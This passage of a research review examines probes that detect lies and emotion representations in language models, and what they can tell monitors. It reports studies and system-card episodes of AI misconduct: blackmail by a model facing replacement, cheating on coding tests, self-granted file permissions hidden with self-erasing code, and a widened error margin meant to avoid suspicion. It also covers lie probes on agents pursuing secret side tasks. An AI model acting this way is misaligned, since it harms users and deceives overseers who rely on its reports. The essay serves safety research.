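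Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the first probe may treat honest replies as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A probe trained in the same way scored only 0.170 on the compliance test, which supports this explanation. It would also explain why the first probe did worse than chance on lies told under pressure, since the honest replies in those scenarios are often the ones that depart from the role.

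It is harder to tell whether models themselves distinguish acting from lying. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures and scored claims that those figures believed but that are now known to be false, such as the existence of a luminous ether. On their scale, false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Training Llama 3.3 70B on a character's answers raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05, although the model stayed in character 98% of the time. A more intensive form of character training raised them by 0.12.

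So the model largely keeps marking a character's false beliefs as false. Falsehoods the character would have believed did score higher than those it would have rejected, so roles have some effect. Sturgeon and colleagues put the claims in the user's message, so the result may not hold for claims the model makes itself. They also acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

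If this is right, a truth probe cannot distinguish acting from lying, because the model represents the statement as false in both cases. A second signal would have to indicate whether the listener is supposed to take the statement seriously. Natarajan and colleagues found a hint of such a signal. When they compared probe scores on the same texts, their control probes, trained on prompts about jokes, role-play and other harmless behaviour, formed a separate group from the deception probes. But the prompts also differed in wording. A direct test would use the same false sentence as a reply to a request for a story and to a request for a fact, with several wordings of each request. None of these studies ran that test, so their results don't show that models fail to separate lying from role-play.

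### The same denial, true or false

Whether the reply "I do not know the answer" is a lie depends on whether the model knows the answer. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of direction on such replies in *The Geometry of Lies*. Their test data came from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies by four open models. The data included cases where a model falsely denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question.

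The first kind, a persona direction, is the average activation for dishonest roles minus the average for honest ones. On Llama 3.3 70B, one built from roles that deny or admit ignorance detected the words of a denial. It flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials, and none of the honest claims to know the answer. Flagging every denial in this dataset gives an AUROC of 0.916 without any activations.

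Al Zami and colleagues then kept only the 78 lies and 112 honest replies with identical wording. The three main persona directions scored 0.71 to 0.72, within the range of random directions, which reached 0.733. Random directions could score that high because the lies and honest replies answered different questions.

The second kind, a knowledge direction, came from comparing 60 questions the model could answer with 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. The same denial followed every question, so the reply's wording could not distinguish the two groups. This direction scored 0.793 on the identical replies. It also beat random directions on a Mistral model and narrowly on a Qwen model, but not on a Gemma model, for which only 34 suitable lies were available.

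The activations in Llama and Mistral probably contain information that the persona directions missed. This information may not be knowledge. A text classifier could tell the two sets of questions apart 95% of the time, so the direction may partly detect the type of question. An ordinary instruction-trained probe at the same layer scored 0.779 on Llama's identical replies, so the wording problem doesn't affect every lie probe equally.

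### Are the labelled lies really lies?

A probe can also score badly because its test labels are wrong. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. For example, a model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it or may just be repeating the sentence by reflex.

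In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) labelled a reply as a lie if it contradicted what the model had said in a neutral setting. When another language model checked these labels with full information, about 25% changed. The researchers trained language models, not probes, to detect the lies. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie included in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. They suggest that playing a role may temporarily change a model's beliefs. Some "lies" would then be sincere, and the detector would learn to spot a change of context. Sturgeon's results are evidence against this for historical roles, but not necessarily for the role of company spokesperson.

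In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) first tried to make sure their labels were correct. They trained 13 models to hide something, such as an assumption that the user is a woman, and kept only replies where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. The models also often used the assumption in new tasks, for instance by choosing feminine forms when translating into French.

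The instruction-trained probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.85 on lies that a prompt had requested and 0.52 on these trained-in lies. The accuracy of a probe trained on answers to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Part of the drop comes from the choice of threshold, since both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75. The instruction-trained probe also did badly when the model was prompted, rather than trained, to hide the user's gender, so it had trouble with that kind of lie even without the training. The "Did you lie?" probe did well on the prompted version, which suggests that training the model to lie lowered this probe's accuracy.

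### What broader training data can achieve

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for lie probes in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds to detect statements the model believes to be false, regardless of intent. In many of the conversations, the assistant gives a true or false answer, the user asks whether it was accurate, and the assistant says yes or no. The dataset includes all four combinations. "Yes" is honest after a true answer and a lie after a false one, so neither the word alone nor the truth of the earlier answer alone determines the label.

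They tested the probes on AI agents that had an ordinary task and a secret second one. After each step, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". The best probe detected steps towards the secret task with an AUROC of 0.987 in one set of environments and 0.980 in another. The best text-based monitors given the agents' actions but not their reasoning scored 0.977 and 0.976, and they cost far more to run. The probe can't have relied only on the secret instruction, because the comparison steps included steps the same agents took before starting the secret task.

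Two experiments with hidden goals tested whether the probes detect more than the text. In the first, two models gave the same denial of a goal that only one of them had, and a probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. The probe may have detected some other difference between the two models. In the second, probes distinguished a single model's true hidden goal from other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997, though the text also differed between goals. Together, the experiments are good evidence that the probes respond to something about the model's relation to the goal, but this could be familiarity, since the model had trained on that goal and not the others.

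Hollinsworth and colleagues report success in the same setting where Cooney and colleagues' probes had performed poorly, so those failures don't show that the models lacked the information. Performance improved as the researchers added training conversations, but they also used more complex probes that read several layers and many tokens, so the improvement can't be attributed to the added data alone. Most of the conversations are artificial, and only 5.5% include written reasoning.

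### One lie in a thousand

Even a very accurate probe produces mostly false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is a lie, and a probe catches 95% of lies and flags 1% of honest replies. In 100,000 replies, the expected numbers are:

| | Lies | Honest replies |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 999 |
| No alarm | 5 | 98,901 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are right. This follows from Bayes' theorem, as the Broca's area result did, although the Bayes factor here is 95 instead of about 2. The false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1% for half the alarms to be right. If one reply in ten were a lie, 91% of the original probe's alarms would be right.

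Real probes may not reach 95% at that false-alarm rate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of lies in one role-play dataset with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the code had set the threshold using individual tokens instead of whole replies. Correcting this reduced the figure to 73.2%. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a high catch rate either. The probe for false statements by AI agents in *AgentDecept* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 18.9% of the agent runs that contained such statements when its threshold was set to flag 1% of neutral turns.

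Researchers often set the probe's threshold using replies to ordinary instructions, so other kinds of honest reply, such as fiction, may cause false alarms more often. Suppose that 5% of honest replies in actual use are fiction, and that the probe flags 30% of those and 1% of the rest. The overall false-alarm rate rises to 2.45%, and fewer than 4% of alarms are correct.

A probe with these error rates is still useful for choosing what to check. Reading the 1,094 flagged replies would uncover 95 of the 100 lies without reading the other 98,906. If a second detector had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, applying it to the flagged replies would leave about 90 lies and 10 false alarms. A second probe trained on similar data wouldn't make independent mistakes, because it would probably flag the same fiction. A person reading the conversation would usually recognise the fiction,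 but couldn't tell a false "I do not know the answer" from an honest one without finding out whether the model can answer the question.

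## What emotion probes show about a model's state

A language model's direction for fear can be active because the model is reading a ghost story, answering a frightened user or continuing a horror script. Before concluding that the model itself is in a fear-like state, researchers need to know whose fear the direction tracks and how often it is active for other reasons. The most detailed evidence comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the model.

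### Building emotion vectors from stories

Sofroniew and colleagues chose 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 one-paragraph stories for each, 12 on each of 100 topics. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, dialogue and circumstances. The researchers ran the model on every story and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards. If $m_e$ is the mean over all the stories for emotion $e$, the emotion vector is

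$$v_e=m_e-\frac{1}{171}\sum_{k}m_k .$$

They then found the directions in which activations varied most on neutral dialogues, and projected these out of every vector.

The stories for each emotion covered the same 100 topics, so topic can't explain the difference between two emotion vectors. But subtracting the overall mean also removes what all the emotional stories share. A high "afraid" score therefore means an activation resembles the frightened stories more than it resembles the average emotional story. A text with no emotion could in principle get any score, just as a fear-against-anger probe might label a recipe "fear".

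The researchers therefore checked the vectors on other texts. In a large collection of documents and conversations, the passages that scored highest for each vector clearly showed the corresponding emotion. In a more demanding test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol, and only the dose changes. Raising it from 1,000 to 8,000 mg increased the "terrified" score in the later layers. Vocabulary and format can't explain the increase, since the prompts differ by only one digit, but the vector could still be tracking danger instead of fear.

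The main axis of variation among the emotion vectors correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, and the second axis correlated at 0.66 with ratings of how intense it is. Sofroniew and colleagues treat this only as a sanity check, because ordinary word embeddings might show the same pattern.

### Whose emotion the vectors track

The emotion vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the text the model is processing or about to write. Scores at the colon after "Assistant", just before a reply begins, had a correlation of 0.87 with scores during the reply, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message.

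To look for separate representations of different people's emotions, the researchers generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant in which they set each speaker's emotion independently. They computed vectors for each speaker's emotion, once from that speaker's own turns and once from the other speaker's turns.

| Comparison | Similarity of the vectors |
|---|---|
| Human's emotion on human turns, assistant's emotion on assistant turns | High |
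| Human's emotion on assistant turns, assistant's emotion on human turns | High |
| Current speaker's emotion, other speaker's emotion | Nearly perpendicular |

The model represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's, but each representation is much the same whether that speaker is the assistant or the user. Renaming the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave very similar vectors. Vectors from third-person stories were closer to the current speaker's than to the other speaker's, so the model seems to use the current-speaker representation for fictional characters too. Sofroniew and colleagues found no representation reserved for the assistant's own emotions, though they can't rule one out.

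The researchers also tested whether the model keeps representing a character's emotion while the character talks about something else. A logistic regression probe trained on such dialogues, including some in which the character hides the emotion, picked the correct emotion out of 15 between 39 and 83% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest scores contained little recognisable emotion. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the generated dialogues. The model could still hold a persistent state in a non-linear form, or it could use attention to retrieve the emotion from earlier tokens when the emotion becomes relevant.

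This makes a high score weak evidence about the assistant. In the highest-scoring transcripts from the model's training, the researchers found that most of the activity came from material the model was reading or from an emotional tone the task called for. In another transcript, the "desperate" score jumped when the model read an executive's email begging a colleague to keep his affair secret, so an alarm based on that score would have detected the executive's desperation.

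### What steering changed

The researchers next tested whether the vectors affect behaviour. They asked the model to choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and used its choices to compute each activity's Elo score, the rating used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity's description raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Against an equally rated rival, those changes would raise an activity's chance of being chosen from 50% to about 77%, or lower it to about 15%. The vectors may have changed how appealing the activity sounded more than they changed the model's mood, because the researchers added them only at the tokens describing it.

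The larger effects were on misconduct. In one test, the model plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, it must write a function that sums a list faster than any legitimate solution can, but a shortcut will pass the tests. The table shows how often the model used blackmail or the shortcut when the researchers added or subtracted a vector 5% as long as a typical activation.

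| Steering | Blackmail | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards desperate | 72% | 100% |
| Away from desperate | 0% | 0% |
| Towards calm | 0% | 0% |
| Away from calm | 66% | 100% |

The effect on cheating extended beyond that function. Across seven impossible coding tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering against "desperate" to 70% with strong steering towards it. For the blackmail test, the researchers used an earlier version of the model because the released version recognised the test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone.

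General disruption is an unlikely explanation, since adding and subtracting the same vector had opposite effects. Unpleasantness doesn't explain the results either, because steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Steering towards anger increased blackmail at lower strengths, but at higher strengths the model wrote such furious messages that it revealed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" also made the model more likely to go along with users' false beliefs, while steering away from these emotions made it harsher.

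Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the model has "functional emotions". They define these as patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on people under the influence of an emotion and produced through representations of emotion concepts. They say this doesn't imply subjective experience.

### Emotional text without emotion words

Earlier studies of emotion in language models generally used texts with phrases like "I was devastated", so their probes could have been detecting emotion words rather than the emotion itself. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, tested this with 96 short vignettes that convey eight emotions through events alone. One describes a table set for two, with an untouched plate across from a photograph and an urn. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote these and 96 neutral vignettes on the same topics. The study also compared the emotional vignettes with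 80 crowdsourced texts that contain emotion words.

The table gives AUROCs for six Llama and Gemma models.

| Probe's task | 1-billion-parameter models | 8- and 9-billion-parameter models |
|---|---|---|
| Separate emotional from neutral vignettes | 1.000 | 0.999 to 1.000 |
| Name the emotion in texts with emotion words | 0.999 to 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Name the emotion in vignettes | 0.933 to 0.954 | 0.981 to 0.989 |
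| Train on texts with emotion words, test on vignettes | 0.809 to 0.852 | 0.921 to 0.943 |
| Train on vignettes, test on texts with emotion words | 0.924 to 0.961 | 0.947 to 0.958 |

The probes don't need emotion words. Keeman goes further: because removing the words impaired only the identification of the emotion, he infers that one mechanism detects whether a text is emotional and another identifies the emotion.

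A difference in difficulty between the two tasks could produce the same result. The naming probe had to learn eight classes from fewer than ten training vignettes each, while the detection probe had to learn two from about 77 each. If a model had one emotion representation that was slightly noisier when the vignettes had no emotion words, naming accuracy would fall first. To show that the mechanisms are separate, Keeman would need an intervention that impairs naming but not detection, and another that does the reverse.

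The perfect detection scores may also be partly due to vocabulary. The probes reached them within three to six layers, which is early for a judgment about what a situation means. Keeman's baseline counted words from fixed lists of emotional and positive or negative terms, so it would miss the connection between "urn" and grief. A classifier trained on the words of the vignettes would be a stricter baseline. Keeman did rule out vividness, since the detection probe classified none of 24 richly detailed neutral stories as emotional.

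Probes trained on vignettes transferred better than those trained on texts with emotion words, and Keeman takes this to mean that the vignettes yield a purer emotion signal. Much of the asymmetry arises because texts with emotion words are easier to classify. Dividing a transferred probe's improvement over chance by that of a probe trained on the same kind of text as the test set adjusts for this difference. In the larger models, the result was 86 to 91% on vignettes and 89 to 92% on texts with emotion words. In the small models, the gap was wider, with 71 to 78% on vignettes and 85 to 92% on texts with emotion words, which supports Keeman's suggestion that a probe trained on emotion words comes to rely on them.

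Keeman's causal evidence is harder to accept, because it suggests that the copied activations carried particular emotions, while Keeman concludes that they carried only a general signal of emotional importance. Keeman copied activations from texts with emotion words into the model's processing of vignettes, and reports success in all 17 pairs where the two emotions differed. The paper defines success as a shift in the model's answer towards the emotion of the source text. By that definition, copying an activation from a text about rage into a vignette about grief made the model more likely to answer "rage".

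It is also unclear how much the activations reflect emotion and how much they reflect topic. Keeman tested whether vignettes about the same emotion produced similar activations across topics. None of the 48 results was significant after correction for multiple tests, but the tests had only 20 to 40% power.

### Emotion readings in the Mythos system card

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on how the company tested the model, used three methods to examine the model's activations during misconduct. The first was the emotion vectors. The second was a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, of which only a few are active at once. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. The third was an activation verbaliser, which describes an activation in words.

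Anthropic took transcripts in which an earlier version of the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. It cut them off just before that action and generated new continuations. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. It deliberated more and acted destructively less often when steered towards frustration or paranoia, or with vectors for personality traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious". Without steering, positive emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before similar moments when the model stopped to think.

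In Sonnet 4.5, steering towards "calm" had prevented blackmail. The results come from different models, vectors and tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but a monitor can't treat signs of calm as evidence of safety. Feature names can also be misleading. When Anthropic strongly amplified a feature named "unsafe and risky code", the model became less likely to search for credentials it shouldn't have, often because it refused to continue.

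The card also includes reverse inferences. In one training task, a bug left the model without a tool for deleting files, so the model emptied them instead. A feature named "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active, and Anthropic says the model internally represented the workaround as morally wrong. That may be right, but the feature could also respond to a character's wrongdoing or to any plan that evades a restriction. Anthropic knew that such false alarms occur, since it had filtered out groups of transcripts in which a feature was active only because the model was reading about a concept or writing fiction.

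Two episodes involved a cover-up. In one, the model used self-erasing code to give itself file permissions it wasn't supposed to have. In the other, it accidentally saw the answer to its task, submitted it, and widened the stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. Features labeled as strategic manipulation were active in both episodes, but Anthropic reports no emotion-vector results for either.

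### Desperation or a lack of options

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) sets out two explanations for the results so far. The first is that emotion vectors capture functional emotions that drive behaviour. The second is that the model represents features of its situation, such as how many options remain or whether anyone is watching. On this view, vectors built from emotional stories pick up part of that representation because people describe such situations in emotional language.

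Peiris proposes running the emotion probes on the two cover-ups. If the probe readings stayed flat while the concealment features were strongly active, the cause of the concealment would lie outside the directions that the emotion vectors cover. Anyone relying on those vectors to catch dangerous behaviour would then miss some of the worst cases.

If emotion probes stayed flat while a model concealed a violation, that would settle the question about monitoring, but not the one about emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues say that emotion representations are only one of many causes of misconduct, so desperation could cause blackmail even if unemotional calculation causes concealment. Active emotion probes wouldn't settle the question about emotions either, because people describe hiding a violation in emotional terms.

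Peiris also suggests comparing the concealment features with individual emotion vectors. Anthropic did this for the "unsafe and risky code" feature and found that the ten most similar vectors were all for unpleasant, intense emotions. The closest had a cosine similarity of only 0.13, so it accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length. The 171 vectors together could account for far more, so it would be better to measure how much of each feature lies in the space they span.

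Some existing evidence fits the situational explanation well. According to Peiris, the system card also describes the model trying to prove something unprovable. Its "desperate" score rose while it was stuck and fell when it settled on a trivial trick, and its "hopeful" and "satisfied" scores then rose as it presented a wrong proof. Peiris thinks the satisfaction would be odd if the vectors reflected emotions, because the model had achieved nothing. I don't find it odd, since people are often pleased with proofs that turn out to be wrong.

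Peiris also argues that if desperation caused the cheating, amplifying it should make the model visibly desperate, whereas some steered transcripts were composed. But desperate people can also act calmly. Peiris later writes that steering with desperation changed the tone of the output but not the behaviour, which is the reverse of what Sofroniew and colleagues found. In their example, the tone stayed composed while cheating on that task rose from 30% to 100%.

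The steering results show that the "desperate" vector overlaps with something the model uses, but not whether "desperation" is the right name for it. Characters in desperate stories usually have few options left, so the vector may represent the shortage of options. Researchers could separate this from the emotion with stories about people who are trapped but composed, like a bomb-disposal expert with a minute left, and people who panic despite having plenty of options. If the vector for having few options increased blackmail and the vector for panic didn't, Peiris would be right about this case.

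### Standards for belief, applied to emotion

Philosophers have developed more detailed criteria for claiming that a probe detects belief than for claiming that it detects emotion. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards and say that an internal state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) asks which of these standards also apply to emotion.

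| Standard | What it requires of a belief | Zare's assessment for emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded beliefs are mostly true where the model should know the answer | No direct counterpart |
| Coherence | They survive rewording and respect logic | Partly supported |
| Uniformity | One way of decoding works for every subject | Not yet established |
| Use | The representation guides what the model does | Strongest evidence |

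Herrmann and Levinstein include accuracy as a criterion because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. Accuracy alone isn't enough, since a probe can be accurate by detecting a confound. Coherence requires a model that strongly believes "Paris is in France" to strongly disbelieve "Paris is not in France". Coherence is easier to test than accuracy because researchers don't need to know which statements are true, but many other properties are equally coherent, including truth in some imaginary world. Uniformity fails if, for example, the direction for truth reverses when the subject changes from cities to numbers.

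Zare argues that accuracy has no counterpart for emotions because an emotion isn't true or false. The nearest equivalent is whether the emotion is appropriate to the situation, which takes a moral judgment to decide. I think this is right for any emotional state of the model's own, but not for its representations of other people's emotions. If a story establishes that a character is afraid, a probe output of "calm" is wrong. So accuracy can be tested for most of what emotion vectors have been shown to do, but not for the claim that the model itself is afraid.

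Zare counts the finding that similar emotions have similar vectors as evidence of coherence, but notes that nobody has systematically tested whether readings hold up when the text is reworded. Sofroniew and colleagues did test negation. When a user said they were not feeling an emotion, its score fell to nearly zero in the late layers, a better result than that of the lie probes that failed on negated statements. Still, it is unclear what logical rules emotions should obey, since fear doesn't entail or contradict anything the way a statement does.

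Zare doesn't count the reuse of the vectors for users, assistants and characters as uniformity, because that standard is about consistency across topics, not across speakers. The high-scoring passages come from varied documents, which is some evidence of uniformity across topics, but measuring a score for each topic would give stronger evidence.

### Whether a causal effect is enough

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary of the study for general readers, defends using emotional language for models. It argues that calling a model "desperate" refers to a measurable pattern with demonstrated effects on behaviour, and that people who refuse such language may fail to understand what a model is doing. On this view, the representations help determine what the assistant does even though they come from learning to portray characters, because the assistant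 is itself a character that the model portrays.

Zare accepts that the vectors have causal effects but considers this a weak form of use. In people, fear also redirects attention, affects memory and prepares the body to act, and the steering experiments don't show such coordinated effects. Zare also raises the more deflationary possibility that the model learned how emotions relate to each other and to behaviour by being trained to predict human writing, which describes these relationships in detail. Steering would then work because the model uses what it learned to predict text, whether or not it has any emotions of its own.

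I think the deflationary account explains the existing results at least as well. Steering along a direction for almost any concept changes what a model writes, so having a causal effect isn't enough to make a representation a state of the model. The effects of the "desperate" vector are more interesting because they resemble those of desperation, but a novelist who isn't desperate would also have a desperate character turn to blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues define "functional emotion" in a limited sense that is compatible with this account, and their evidence supports the term in that sense, but many readers will take it to mean more.

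Zare requires that an emotion representation track the system's own history and circumstances, beyond what human emotion concepts can explain, before we attribute the emotion to the model itself. Researchers could begin to test this by giving a coding agent a log of failed tests, described as either its own work or another agent's. If the "desperate" score and the rate of cheating on the next task rose equally in both cases, the score would reflect the failures in the log regardless of whose they were. If both rose more when the failures were described as the agent's own, the score would reflect something about the agent's position. However, a model that is good at portraying a struggling programmer would also produce that result.
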